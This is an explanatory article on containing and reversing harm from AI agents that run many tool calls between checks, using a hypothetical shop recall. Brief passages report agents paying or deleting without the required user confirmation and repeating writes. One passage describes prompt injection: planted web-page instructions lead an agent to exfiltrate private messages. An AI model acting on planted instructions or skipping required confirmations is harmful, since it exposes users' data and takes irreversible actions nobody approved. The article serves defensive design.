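# Limiting and Undoing the Damage When AI Agents Act in Batches

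## How agents issue actions in batches, and why undoing them is hard

An AI agent is a language model with access to software tools, so it can change files, move money or send messages as well as produce text. Agents often request many actions at once, or work through dozens of them before a person or a checking program looks at the outcome. If one action is wrong, it may take effect before anyone notices. Database designers and the engineers who run large networks of services have worked for decades on parts of the problem of limiting and undoing such damage. Researchers are now adapting their methods to agents, which are more awkward to handle than ordinary programs because nobody writes down their sequence of actions in advance.

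### Agents, tool calls and turns

There is no generally agreed definition of an agent. Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, offers a workable one in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which defines an agent as any AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, calling outside services or messaging other agents.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the usual arrangement. A developer lists the available operations and the form of their inputs. The model emits a structured request, called a *tool call*, that names a tool and supplies its arguments. Software outside the model, called the *runtime*, carries out the operation and adds the result to the conversation. Some calls only return text to the model, such as the status of an order. Others also change something outside the model, and that change is the call's *effect*. Since a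 tool call is only text until the runtime acts on it, the runtime is the natural place to delay, refuse or record an action.

One round trip through this loop is a *turn*: the model outputs one or more tool calls, the runtime executes them, and the results go back to the model. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives the example of a request to fix a program's failing tests. In the first turn the agent runs the tests and gets three failures. In the second it reads two files, and in the third it edits one of them and runs the tests again. A closing message in plain text then reports the fix. Control never returns to the developer's own code between the first turn and the last, unless the developer has arranged for that. (Usage studies sometimes apply "turn" to the whole stretch from a user's message to the agent's next stop, which can contain many round trips. The narrower sense is the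 useful one here.)

### Why models request several calls at once

Every round trip requires a model call and a wait, so an agent that makes three independent searches one at a time wastes both model calls and time.

*W&D* (Lin, Liew and colleagues, 2026) measured the savings from batching calls on 100 questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web-search problems. With one call per turn, OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 66% correctly. The full set cost $102.50, and each question took about 1,523 seconds. With three calls per turn, it answered 68% correctly, the set cost $65.70, and each question took about 904 seconds. The average number of turns fell from 45.7 to 23.8. The model reasons once for all three calls, and the calls run at the same time.

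Redundant calls sometimes improved accuracy too. In one case, a tool failed to read a PDF of university tuition fees and returned an invented figure. The agent that made single calls accepted it, while the agent that made several got conflicting figures and searched again.

All of these calls were reads, though. A redundant search does little harm, while a redundant refund costs a shop the price of the goods. *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey, likewise describes parallel reads as relatively safe but warns that parallel writes can interfere with one another and leave a system in an inconsistent state. So the evidence that batching helps comes from the setting where it is least dangerous. Yet by default, Claude models may request several calls in one response, whether they are reads or writes, unless the developer turns this off. According to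 Anthropic's *Parallel tool use*, the developer decides whether to run those calls side by side or one after another.

### Three kinds of batch

A *batch* is a set of tool calls that run before anyone or anything checks the outcome. The smallest common case is several parallel calls in a single turn. The model writes all of them before it sees any result, so an error that the first result would have exposed is already in the rest.

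A batch can also be a series of calls made one after another between two checks. The model reads each result along the way, and this may be enough of a check to catch a call that fails with an error message. But if the model has misunderstood the task, it is likely to carry the misunderstanding from turn to turn, and the batch lasts until the next check by a test, a reviewer or the user.

Such runs can be long. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. Each user message set off about 10 actions on average, and sometimes over 100. Messages from users the study rated as expert set off about 12, and those from novices about five. The earlier autonomy study found that these runs lasted a median of around 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest one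 in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. It also found that new users let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions behind them. The experienced users also interrupted more often, so they had not just stopped watching. All these figures come from sessions with a person at the keyboard, and unattended runs presumably go longer between checks.

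A model can also write a short program that calls the tools, an option Anthropic documents for developers. The model can then process several hundred records in a loop with a single output.

The third kind of batch is the joint work of several agents. *SwarmBench* (2026) defines an agent swarm as a system in which one orchestrating agent plans the task, creates subagents during the work, coordinates them and combines their results. One kind of batch can contain another. In the system described in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), the main agent starts parallel subagents by putting several "spawn" calls into one response, and each subagent then makes its own series of calls. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* describes tens to hundreds of parallel subagents in one session, and the documentation for dynamic workflows suggests using them for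 jobs such as a 500-file migration.

Several agents can also interfere with each other. Early versions of the terminal agent gave subagents the same tools as the main agent, which caused conflicts when both tried to update the to-do list at the same time. Similar conflicts over something more important than a to-do list could do more harm.

### Sixty calls in a product recall

In a hypothetical example, an online shop learns that 20 of its orders contain a recalled product and asks its agent to cancel them. Each order takes three calls, one to change the order record, one to refund the customer's card, and one to email the customer, for a total of 60. The agent could issue all 60 calls in a single turn, handle one order per turn over 20 turns, or give five orders to each of four subagents.

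The three calls look much alike to the model, since each has a tool name, a few arguments and a success message, but they affect different systems. The order record is in the shop's own database, so the shop can restore the earlier value, which is called a *rollback*. The refund goes through a payment service, whose records the shop cannot restore. At best, the shop can charge the customer again, and both entries stay on the card statement. The email is in the customer's inbox, and the shop can send a correction, but the customer may already have read the original.

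Suppose the agent misread a product code and two of the 20 orders had nothing to do with the recall. Six of the 60 calls are then wrong, but all six return success, so no error handler runs. When someone notices, the shop can quickly restore the two order records, but it has to charge both customers again, and they may dispute the charges. Both customers have also read that a safe product is dangerous, and may have thrown it away.

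Or suppose the agent makes no mistake, but the payment service stops responding partway through. Eleven refunds have gone through, one has timed out and eight were never sent, while all 20 emails tell customers that their money is on its way. Xu and colleagues list this kind of failure as a "partial commit". The refund that timed out is the hardest to deal with, because nobody at the shop knows whether it happened. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, consider a very similar agent, which creates an invoice, updates a business record and notifies a customer. They point out that a timeout does not show whether the remote service acted, so repeating the whole workflow can duplicate irreversible effects, and stopping can leave a legitimate obligation unmet.

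In Anthropic's autonomy study, Claude classified nearly a million sampled tool calls and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Close to half of the sampled calls came from software engineering, where much of the work is easy to revert. The share for a particular agent can differ greatly from this average. In the shop's batch, a third of the calls are emails.

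### Why one transaction cannot cover all three services

Databases solved a version of this problem long ago with the *transaction*, a group of changes that takes effect wholly or not at all. If the recall involved only the 20 order records, the shop could wrap the changes in one transaction, and if a crash occurred at the twelfth, the database would discard the first eleven. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) explains that the system logs enough information to reverse every change. It also typically locks the records until the transaction *commits*, or makes its changes final, so other work has to wait. The database can do this because it holds the data and every request for them passes through it. The shop can't do the same for the payment service or the customer's inbox, because it neither holds their data nor handles every request to them.

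Two-phase commit extends a transaction across several systems. A coordinator first asks every participant to prepare its change and promise that it can still either commit or drop it. If all agree, the coordinator tells them to commit; otherwise it tells them to drop the change. Every participant has to support the protocol and hold its locks in the meantime. Reactive Design Patterns' *Saga* notes that a shared lock across participants uses a lot of resources, and that some failures make it impossible to obtain, such as a network fault that cuts the participants off from one another. The shop would have trouble even getting outside services to take part, because an email server has no "prepare" step that would let the sender withdraw a message after the server has accepted it, and a payment company has little reason to let a customer's software hold locks on its ledgers.

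Recent work on agents describes the same limit. Zhu and colleagues state that a local transaction cannot make an uncooperative remote service atomic (all-or-nothing). In *Atomix*, Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) built a runtime that groups tool calls into transactions, but they acknowledge that no layer above the tools can guarantee all-or-nothing release across different services. If the runtime holds two irreversible actions until the end, the first may succeed and the second may then fail.

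Resetting the agent does not undo its actions either. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates what an agent has in its context from what it has changed in the world, because the two follow different rules for rollback. A runtime can restore the agent's memory from a checkpoint, but Mohammadi and colleagues observe that this leaves the email, the booking or the remote update in place. Resetting can also cause more damage, because an agent restored to a point before the refunds has no record of them in its context and may issue them again. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of memory, state and governance in long-running agents, lists such duplicates after a restart among the known failures.

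Another difficulty is that ordinary runtimes typically treat each tool request as an independent operation, as *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) points out. The runtime therefore has no information linking three particular calls out of the 60 to the same order, or linking an email that promises money to the refund that failed. Also, only 27 of the 435 works that *Always-On Agents* coded expose any rollback mechanism. That count is at best a rough indication of how rare rollback is, because many of the other works deal with memory and may have had no reason to offer it.

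### Sagas and bulkheads

Two older ideas replace the single large transaction. Garcia-Molina and Salem were dealing with database transactions that ran for hours or days and kept everyone else waiting. They proposed splitting such a task into steps that each take effect immediately, and pairing each step with a *compensating action* that offsets it if the task cannot finish. They called the whole sequence a *saga*. One of their examples, similar to the shop's recall, was a purchase order that passes through inventory, accounting and shipping.

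Compensation differs from rollback. To cancel a seat on a flight, the system subtracts one from the current number of reservations. It cannot restore the old number, because other passengers have booked in the meantime. While a saga is running, others can see and act on its half-finished results. A saga also needs a compensating action for each step it may have to reverse, and no action adequately compensates for an email that a customer has read.

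*Bulkheads* limit the *blast radius* of a fault, which is how much damage sagas will then have to repair. In a ship, bulkheads are partitions that divide the hull into watertight compartments, so that one hole does not sink the vessel. Michael Nygard brought the term into software design in *Release It!*, a book on building systems that survive real use. The second edition gives the example of two copies of an application running on one server, where one carries on when the other crashes. For the shop, a bulkhead might stop trouble with one group of orders from using up the refund budget for the rest.

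Before the shop lets its agent start on the 20 orders, someone has to settle a series of questions, roughly in this order because the later answers lean on the earlier ones:

1. Which of the three calls can the shop undo, and how completely?
2. How many calls may run before something checks the outcome: three, 15 or all 60?
3. What separates one batch from the next, so that a fault in one does not spread?
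4. When do effects become final, and can the emails wait until the refunds have gone through?
5. If the payment service fails at the twelfth refund, what should the runtime undo, in what order, and what should it finish instead?
6. Does a person approve each refund, the list of 20 orders, or the plan behind it?
7. When a customer complains, how does the shop get from the wrong refund back to the misread product code, and find everything else that the misreading touched?
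8. If the runtime contains and repairs a failure by itself, how do the people responsible for the agent learn that it happened?

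## Sorting actions by how far they can be undone

To decide which calls may share a batch, a runtime needs information about what each tool changes and what it would take to undo the change. A tool's name is a poor guide, since `update_order` might add a note to a record or cancel a shipment. Someone therefore has to classify every tool by how far its effects can be undone before the agent may batch it.

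### From Gray's three kinds of action to five classes

Database researchers faced the same question four decades before designers of AI agents did. In *The Transaction Concept*, Gray (1981) sorted the actions inside a transaction into three kinds. *Unprotected* actions, such as writing to a scratch file, need no undoing. *Protected* actions, such as ordinary database updates, can be undone, and the system must undo them if the transaction fails. *Real* actions cannot be undone, so the system has to defer them until the transaction commits. Gray's examples of real actions were operations on cash dispensers and airplane wings.

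Gray then found a case that fitted none of the three categories. A travel agency that books a flight, a car and a hotel completes a separate transaction with each company. If the customer cancels the trip, the agency has to compensate for each booking, as in a saga. Many outside services that an AI agent calls work this way.

The Atomix runtime follows the same tradition. Mohammadi and colleagues sort effects by whether compensation can undo them and by whether the runtime can delay them. Their main classes, together with one for reads, give five:

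| Class | What puts a tool in it | What is left after undoing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | It changes nothing outside the model | Nothing to undo | Look up an order |
| Deferrable | The change goes to storage that the runtime controls, so the runtime can hold it back until commit | Nothing, if the runtime drops the change before commit | Edit a private copy of a file |
| Reversible | The change takes effect at once, but its owner can restore the earlier state | Nothing that matters to anyone | Change a field in the shop's database |
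| Reversible at a cost | A compensating action exists, but it leaves a loss | A fee, a delay or an extra entry on a statement | Cancel a hotel booking that carries a cancellation fee |
| Irreversible | No compensating action is adequate | The harm itself | Email a customer |

A runtime can delay an email too, but it can't undo one it has sent, so email belongs in the last row. Mohammadi and colleagues call their version of this class "irreversible-gated", meaning the runtime holds the call until commit.

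The table is safest to use from the bottom up. Every tool starts as irreversible and moves up only when someone can show that it meets the condition for a higher category. If a specific call can offset the tool's effect, the tool is reversible at a cost. If that call restores everything anyone cares about, the tool is reversible. If the runtime can first make the change where nobody else sees it, the tool is deferrable. If the tool cannot change anything, it is read-only.

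The class should be recorded along with whether the tool is idempotent and which resources it reads and writes. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, treat idempotence as independent of how far an action can be undone. Cancelling an order twice has the same effect as cancelling it once, although the cancellation may be hard to reverse. Adding an item to a cart is easy to reverse, but doing it twice puts two items in the cart. They cite work by Li (2026) in which frontier agents repeated a write in 56–74% of episodes where the first attempt was still under way or the request had arrived twice. The resources matter because two calls that are safe separately may interfere when they use the same one.

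### The three calls in the recall

The email to the customer is plainly irreversible. The other two calls are less clear.

Kovalenko and Redchych, whose test tasks include a simulated shop, class cancelling an order as irreversible, along with paying and refunding, even though the order record looks simple to roll back. They draw the line "by consequence, not by mechanism". In the recall, the consequence depends on who acts on the record. If the warehouse sees the two mistaken cancellations and sells the last units to someone else, restoring the record does not bring the goods back. The change can be undone for a day if the shop reserves the stock that long, and perhaps only for minutes if it doesn't.

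The refund is reversible with cost, as long as the shop can charge the card again. Gray's example of compensation was a further payment to someone who had been underpaid. Recovering a mistaken refund is harder, because the customer may object to giving the money back. Mohammadi and colleagues classify refundable purchases as reversible with cost and money transfers as irreversible, and a refund resembles both. A shop that keeps no card details should treat its refunds as irreversible.

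### Arguments, time and company

The same tool can fall at either end of the table, depending on the arguments of the call. Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference* documents a tool that runs any query on a BigQuery database, from a `SELECT` that reads data to a `DELETE` that removes them. (MCP is the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools.) A single fixed label for that tool has to describe the most destructive query it could run. *SEP-1862* (SamMorrowDrums, 2025), a proposal to change the standard, describes the same problem with a file-managing tool, which must be marked as destructive even if a particular call only reads. The proposal would allow labels that depend on the call's arguments, with the fixed label as a fallback. Google's simpler remedy is a separate tool for read-only queries, which its documentation tells users to prefer if possible. The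 shop could likewise split `update_order` into one tool that adds notes and another that cancels orders.

Some actions can be undone only for a limited time. A deletion, for example, is reversible until someone empties the trash. A class of such actions should carry a deadline, such as "reversible until the warehouse collects the order at 5 p.m.", and a batch that starts at 4:55 may pass the deadline halfway through. An action can also become irreversible when someone else uses its result. Gray described this problem in databases. If a second transaction reads the output of the first and commits, undoing the first would require undoing the second, which is no longer possible. Databases prevent this by hiding unfinished changes from other transactions, but the shop can't hide a refund from the customer who received it.

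Whether a call can be undone may depend on other calls in the same batch, and this dependence is the hardest to spot. A deleted file can be restored while a backup exists, and deleting the backup loses nothing while the file exists. A batch that deletes both is irreversible, though a review of each tool separately would pass them. The threat model in *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026), a runtime for long-lived agents, includes an attacker who induces a model to combine actions that seem plausible one at a time. Such combinations can also occur without an attacker. Suppose the shop's agent can tidy up cancelled orders by removing the stored card details. This is normally good practice, but after a mistaken refund it leaves the shop unable to charge the customer again. A sensible precaution is to record what each undo relies on (the trash, the backup, the stored card) and to keep any call that alters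 it out of the same batch.

Even actions that only read data can cause harm when combined with other actions. In a review of its labels for tools, Model Context Protocol (2026) discusses what the programmer Simon Willison named the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An agent with all three may follow instructions that an attacker has planted in a web page, read the user's messages and send them out, after which nobody can recall them. Users often combine tools from several suppliers in one session, so a supplier that labels its email search as read-only can't know whether another supplier's tool can send data out.

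### The class of a whole batch

A batch that the shop must be able to undo whole is only as reversible as its least reversible member. Number the classes from 0 for read-only to 4 for irreversible, and let *r*(*a*) be the number for call *a*. Then the number for a batch *B* satisfies

*r*(*B*) ≥ max *r*(*a*), taken over all calls *a* in *B*.

The relation is "at least" rather than "equals" because of combinations such as the file and its backup. A batch of all 60 calls is in class 4. So is a batch of the three calls for a single order, because it contains an email. A batch of 20 changes to order records is in class 2, and a batch of 20 refunds is in class 3.

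Batch size also matters within class 3, because the chance of reversing every action falls as the batch grows. Suppose, for illustration, that each attempt to charge a customer again has a 5% chance of failing, independently of the others. The shop then has a 95% chance of recovering one mistaken refund, but only a 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, chance of recovering all 20.

### Who declares the class

A tool's author knows its code best, and MCP gives authors a way to describe the tool. The server, which is the program that offers the tools, can attach four optional hints to each one: whether it is read-only, whether its changes are destructive, whether it is idempotent, and whether it deals with outside parties. MCP added the hints in March 2025, and *MCP Tool Annotations* (Nuri, 2025), a guide updated in October 2026, lists the same four. The client, which is the software on the agent's side, can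 use them to skip a confirmation before a read, show a warning before a deletion, or retry an idempotent call that failed.

These hints do not match the five classes. MCP treats "additive" as the opposite of "destructive" and advises tool authors to mark additive operations as non-destructive. An email only adds a message to an inbox, so an honest author could mark an email tool as non-destructive. Kovalenko and Redchych mark theirs as destructive because the recipients will have read the message. The hints also do not distinguish an action that is reversible at a cost from one that is final. Kovalenko and Redchych cite a census of 98,291 registered tools, which found that the hints were widespread but too coarse to show what a call does.

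The hints can also be false, since whoever runs a server can label a tool read-only even if it deletes files. Justin Spahr-Summers, who helped create MCP, asked during the original review how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. As a compromise, the standard requires clients to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and lets each client decide how much weight to give them. In practice, most clients trust a server because the user installed it.

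A false "destructive" hint wastes time, but a false "read-only" hint can lead to destroyed data. The runtime can therefore accept "destructive" from any server, but "read-only" only from servers that the deployer runs or has checked. Restricting what a tool can do is safer than relying on its hints. If a tool's database password permits only reads, the tool can't write to that database, even if its hint is wrong. For anything that needs a guarantee, Model Context Protocol recommends network controls or sandboxing, which confines a program to a restricted environment.

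The deployer also knows things that no tool author can, such as when the warehouse collects orders and whether the shop may charge a card again. Atomix relies on this knowledge by having whoever connects a tool write a short adapter, about 17 lines of code, that gives the tool's class, the resources it may touch and any compensating action. Naming too many resources makes calls wait for one another unnecessarily, while naming too few lets conflicting changes through. Giving the wrong class is worse, since Mohammadi and colleagues found that irreversible messages then escaped the gate. Writing adapters is a modest task for a shop with a dozen tools, but an agent that discovers new tools while it runs may call one before any person has seen it.

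That gap is one reason to let a language model do the sorting. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this as groundwork for a study of how people supervise agents. Yan gathered 538 tools from 36 MCP servers and had three people independently label 120 of them by what they do, such as read, create, modify, delete, send or spend. A tool could have several labels. Claude Sonnet 5 then labelled the same tools from their names, descriptions and input formats. Yan used 20 tools to refine the instructions and kept 100 for the test.

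The model's full set of labels matched the human set for 69.0% of those 100 unseen tools. Its main action matched for 90.0%, a measure that doesn't count missing or extra secondary labels as errors. The model did much better than simpler methods, matching the full set for 72.5% of all 120 tools, compared with 43.3% for a search for action words such as "delete". Yan deliberately included many ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so the scores are probably lower than they would be on an ordinary collection.

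For batching, though, the errors matter more than the average. Yan simulated a rule that forbade each kind of action in turn, and the model's labels let through 14% of the tools that the rule should have stopped. At that rate, if a shop had seven tools that can send, spend or delete, about one would get past the rule. The labels were also inconsistent for difficult tools. When Yan classified ten of them ten times each, five received different action labels, while the labels for ten clear tools never changed. A runtime should at least store one label for each tool, as Yan's does, so that its class doesn't change between batches.

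The model also never saw the arguments of a call, so it could not tell a `SELECT` from a `DELETE`. The labels describe what a tool does, which is not enough to determine how far an action can be undone. "Spend", for example, does not show whether the money can be recovered. Yan concludes that the classifier is not reliable enough to serve as a security boundary on its own. It could still draft labels for a person to check, starting with the tools whose labels change between runs.

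### Teaching the classes to the agent

The approaches above put the class in the runtime, where it constrains the agent from outside. Kovalenko and Redchych tried to train the agent itself to take the class into account. They built EffectWorld, a simulated environment in which every tool has one of four declared effects. A *pure* tool computes an answer from its arguments alone, a *read* tool reads stored data, a *write* tool makes a change that can be corrected later, and a *destructive* tool deletes data, reaches other people or moves money.

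Each tool also declares its *footprint*, a pattern that names the resources it reads and writes. For example, the tool that updates a calendar event reads and writes `event:{event_id}`, with the identifier taken from the call's arguments. If the identifier is unknown in advance, the pattern covers every event. A program can use these patterns to determine that calls on different events may run together, but writes to the same event must run in order.

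The declarations also let a program check whether a run was safe. A run passes if the user confirmed every destructive call beforehand, the agent never repeated a non-idempotent write, and the agent read the current state before each change. The program replays the calls and needs no human or AI judge.

Kovalenko and Redchych used the environment to generate examples of correct behaviour, mixed them with public data, and fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model. On new tasks with the office tools it had trained on, success rose from 53% to 99%. In an online shop whose 17 tools it had never seen, success rose from 74% to 83%. Training the model to ask for confirmation did not transfer as well. The original model had made 94 unconfirmed destructive calls in 498 office tasks, and training almost eliminated them. But in the shop, the original model made seven such calls in 547 tasks, while the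 fine-tuned versions in their first comparison made 24 and 37. Each version paid without asking in 13 to 19 of the 28 purchase tasks.

This is probably because the model never saw the declarations, so it tied the habit to particular tool names. Writing the declared effects into the tool descriptions and varying the tool names during training reduced the unconfirmed calls from 24 to 19, too small a change to be statistically reliable. Larger models may generalise better, but an agent that reliably asks before deleting a calendar event may still refund a card without asking during the recall. The runtime should itself check the call's class before executing it.

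### Tools that nobody has classified

Some tools will reach the agent without a label, and the runtime needs a rule for them. If it treats them as harmless, it may run an irreversible call in the middle of a large batch, and nobody will learn of the mistake until after the call has taken effect. Treating them as irreversible may delay a harmless search, but that mistake is recoverable.

A rough calculation can help decide whether to check a call to an unlabelled tool before it runs. Let *p* be the chance that the tool is irreversible, *q* the chance that the call is wrong, *L* the loss if a wrong call goes through, and *c* the cost of the check. If the check catches the error, it is worth making when *pqL* > *c*. Suppose that *p* is 10%, *q* is also 10% (two wrong orders out of 20), and *L* is $100. The expected loss is then $1 per call, so a one-minute check that costs 50 cents is worthwhile.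 These figures are invented, and the main difficulty is that nobody knows *p* for a tool that nobody has examined.

MCP's defaults are cautious. They treat a tool without hints as able to change things, possibly destructive, unsafe to repeat and in contact with outsiders. But many servers ship without hints, and clients differ in how strictly they apply these defaults. Developers of autonomous agents tend to see confirmations as a hindrance and rely on sandboxing, which can protect files on a computer but doesn't prevent harm from an email that the agent has permission to send.

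Yan tested a cautious fallback that sent the model's low-confidence labels to the user. It cut the share of forbidden tools that could run without review from 14% to 11%, but raised the share of unnecessary interruptions from 4% to 7%. The gain was small because the model's confidence was seldom low, even when its labels were wrong, and only three of the 120 tools fell below the confidence threshold. A cautious default therefore protects against missing labels much better than against wrong labels given with high confidence.

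The default also depends on how the file format treats missing and empty fields. In Zhang's runtime, the operator can list the external effects a task is allowed to have. Leaving the field out adds no restriction, while an empty list forbids every effect. In an older version of the format, an empty list meant no restriction. Other permission checks still apply, but an operator who misremembers the convention could add no restriction when they meant to forbid every effect.

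For the shop, the better default is to treat a tool's actions as irreversible until someone classifies them. The shop can recover the lost speed by classifying reads first. Reads are the easiest to verify, because the shop can issue credentials that permit only reading. They also have the best-documented benefit from batching, in the parallel web searches that Lin and colleagues timed. When a supplier changes a tool's description or inputs, the tool should become unclassified again until someone reviews it.

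## Choosing how many actions to run between checks

Once the shop knows which calls it can undo, it has to decide how many to run before checking the results. The agent could stop after every order (three calls), after every five orders (15 calls) or only at the end (60 calls). Frequent checks limit the damage, but each one takes time, and a person who makes too many may stop paying attention. The best number depends on whether calls fail independently or one mistake repeats through the batch. All probabilities and costs for the shop are illustrative.

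### Errors that affect one call at a time

Suppose each call independently has a 1% chance of being wrong. A batch of *n* calls then contains at least one error with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Calls per batch | Number of batches | Chance that a batch contains an error | Expected errors in all 60 calls | Expected sound calls in faulty batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 3% | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 15 | 4 | 14% | 0.6 | 7.8 |
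| 60 | 1 | 45% | 0.6 | 26.6 |

Smaller batches do not make the agent more accurate. It makes 0.6 errors on average in every row. Batch size changes how much takes effect before a check, and how much good work the shop loses if it responds to an error by undoing the whole batch. With one batch of 60, it would on average reverse more than 26 correct calls to get rid of 0.6 wrong ones. (If the shop can find the faulty call, it can keep the rest, but that search has its own difficulties.)

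As with the 20 refunds discussed earlier, the chance of undoing everything falls as the batch grows. If the shop can undo each record change or refund 98% of the time, the chance of undoing all 40 is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%. For a single order, the shop has to undo only two calls, and the chance of undoing both is about 96%.

### Errors that repeat

An agent's errors are often not independent. If the agent writes the wrong refund amount into its email template, every later customer gets the wrong figure. A check that finds the error also prevents the agent from repeating it.

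To find the best batch size for this case, consider a long run of orders with a check after every *n* orders. Let *C* be the cost of a check, *L* the chance per order that a persistent error starts, and *D* the damage from each wrong order. Once the error starts, every order is wrong until a check catches it.

Checking costs *C*/*n* per order. An error may start anywhere in a batch, so on average it spoils about half of the batch, or *n*/2 orders. (The exact figure is (*n* + 1)/2, but the extra half adds the same amount at every batch size.) The expected damage per order is therefore *LDn*/2, and the total cost per order is

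*C*/*n* + *LDn*/2.

The first term falls as batches grow, and the second rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives the cheapest size:

*n* = √(2*C*/(*LD*)).

If a check costs $2, a persistent error starts in one order out of 1,000, and a wrong order costs $10, the best batch size is √(4/0.01), or 20 orders. The shop would run the whole recall as one batch and check it at the end. If a wrong order costs $1,000, perhaps because customers throw away expensive goods, the best size is two orders. Because of the square root, a wrong order that costs 100 times as much reduces the best batch to only one-tenth the size.

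Rough estimates are also good enough because of the square root. At 20 orders per batch, checks and damage each cost about 10 cents per order, or 20 cents in total. At 10 or 40 orders per batch, the total is 25 cents. So a shop that overestimates *L* by a factor of four chooses batches half the ideal size and pays only a quarter more than it needed to.

*C* includes only the fixed cost of a check, such as interrupting someone and waiting for them to find the right screen. If the reviewer also spends 30 seconds on each order, that time doesn't affect the best batch size, because the total is the same however the orders are grouped. A cheap automatic check can justify much smaller batches. Even if a wrong order costs only $10, cutting the cost of a check from $2 to two cents reduces the best batch size from 20 orders to two.

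*L* is the hardest of the three numbers to estimate. If an agent has handled 20 orders without a persistent error, the shop can say with 95% confidence only that *L* is below about 14%. If *L* were 14%, the best batch size would be between one and two orders. The shop would need about 3,000 orders without a persistent error to show that *L* is below 0.1%. A new agent, or an old one with a new model or new instructions, should therefore start with small batches and move to larger ones as it completes more orders without a persistent error.

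The formula also assumes that the total damage is the sum of the damage from each order. Twenty wrong emails may do more than 20 times the harm of one if customers compare them and a newspaper reports the mistake. That would favour smaller batches.

### Checks that miss the error

So far, every check catches the error. Suppose instead that each check catches it with probability *d*, independently of earlier checks. On average, the error then lasts until the (1/*d*)th check. It spoils half of the batch in which it starts and all of each later batch, so the expected number of wrong orders is

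*n*/2 + *n*(1/*d* − 1) = *n*(1/*d* − 1/2),

and the best batch size becomes

*n* = √(*C* / (*LD*(1/*d* − 1/2))).

When *d* is 1, this is the earlier formula. With the $2 check and $10 of damage per order, lowering *d* to 0.136 reduces the best batch size from 20 orders to about five. Less reliable checks therefore need to be more frequent, as long as each one has an independent chance of catching the error. The discussion of approvals covers how often reviewers catch errors in practice.

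Even then, if an error is present from the first order of the recall, four checks that each have a 13.6% chance of catching it together have only a 44% chance of doing so before the job ends. If every check compares the emails with the same wrong template, the checks are not independent, and the fourth is no more likely to find the error than the first.

A serious objection is that more checks may themselves lower *d*. Someone who reviews one batch a day may read it carefully, but may click through the fiftieth request of the afternoon. If a check after every 20 orders catches the error 80% of the time, the error spoils 15 orders on average. If the shop checks every five orders instead, the catch rate must stay above about 29% to improve on that. At 20%, the error spoils 22.5 orders on average, even though the shop runs four times as many checks.

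So the formula for imperfect checks is reliable only where *d* doesn't depend on *n*. That is roughly true of a program that compares each refund with the price of the order, since it works as well on the thousandth order as on the first. It probably isn't true of a human reviewer. The shop can use frequent automatic checks for errors that a program can recognise, and save its reviewers for fewer, larger decisions.

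### Starting with one order

The square-root formula treats an error as equally likely to start at any order. But a new template or newly written script is most likely to be wrong from the beginning, so its first batch should be much smaller than the rest.

Software engineers have a standard method for this. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter in its handbook on running large services, defines a *canary* as a partial, time-limited release of a change, which engineers evaluate before going further. In the chapter's example, a new version of a service fails on 20% of requests. If engineers release it to everyone, 20% of all requests fail. If they first send it 5% of the traffic, only 1% fail overall. Google calls this model very simple and clearly flawed, since it assumes an even load and the same detection time in both cases. It also notes that the canary's errors barely show in the overall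 figures, so engineers have to look at the new version's error rate separately.

The shop's recall covers 20 orders, so one order is 5% of it. The agent could cancel one order, wait for a check, cancel four more, wait again, and then cancel the other 15. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the email template is wrong from the start, and each order affected costs $10. With a single check at the end, the expected damage is $10. A $2 check after the first order that reliably catches the error reduces the expected damage to 50 cents.

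A canary can reveal a problem only if it includes an action that the problem affects. The misread product code affected only two of the 20 orders, so one order chosen at random has a 10% chance of being affected, and five orders have a 45% chance of including at least one that is. Even then, the reviewer has to notice that the order does not belong. A larger canary represents the whole population better but does more damage if the change is bad, according to an account by New Relic, which sells monitoring software, of a 2018 talk by Google engineer Štěpán Davidovič. The shop can improve the odds by choosing its first orders deliberately, for instance one paid by card, one paid with a gift voucher and one that contains several products. Google notes that the more alike the requests are, the fewer of them a canary needs.

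The timing of the check also matters. A check run two minutes after the first cancellation can show that the refund amount is right, but not that the customer will call tomorrow to ask why. Davidovič's point about speed applies here, since a slower rollout gives better data but delays the work. If the product is dangerous, a day's delay may be worse than a few clumsy emails.

Google also strongly advises against running several canaries at once, because they can contaminate each other's results and make the state of the system harder to follow. If four subagents each start with one order at the same time, an error in their shared template will reach four customers instead of one. It would be better for one subagent to complete and check an order before the other three start.

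Google also warns that overly strict criteria for a good canary cause many false alarms, which may lead operators to disable or ignore the process. This supports the objection about reviewers. The chapter recommends choosing a few measures, perhaps no more than a dozen, that reflect real problems for users. For the shop, these could be the refund amount, the product code and the wording of the email.

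### Evidence from software teams

The closest thing to field evidence on batch size comes from software delivery. DORA, a Google Cloud research programme, has spent years studying how software teams work. According to DORA's *Working in small batches*, small batches predict both how well a team delivers software and how well its organisation performs. They shorten the wait for feedback and make problems easier to sort out. DORA's guide to its performance metrics adds that smaller changes are easier to recover from when they fail.

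DORA attributes large batches to the high fixed overhead of handing work from one team to the next, which also leads to large batches in the square-root formula. When a release needed weeks of testing by a separate department, it made sense to put months of changes into it. Automated testing reduced that overhead and made small releases practical.

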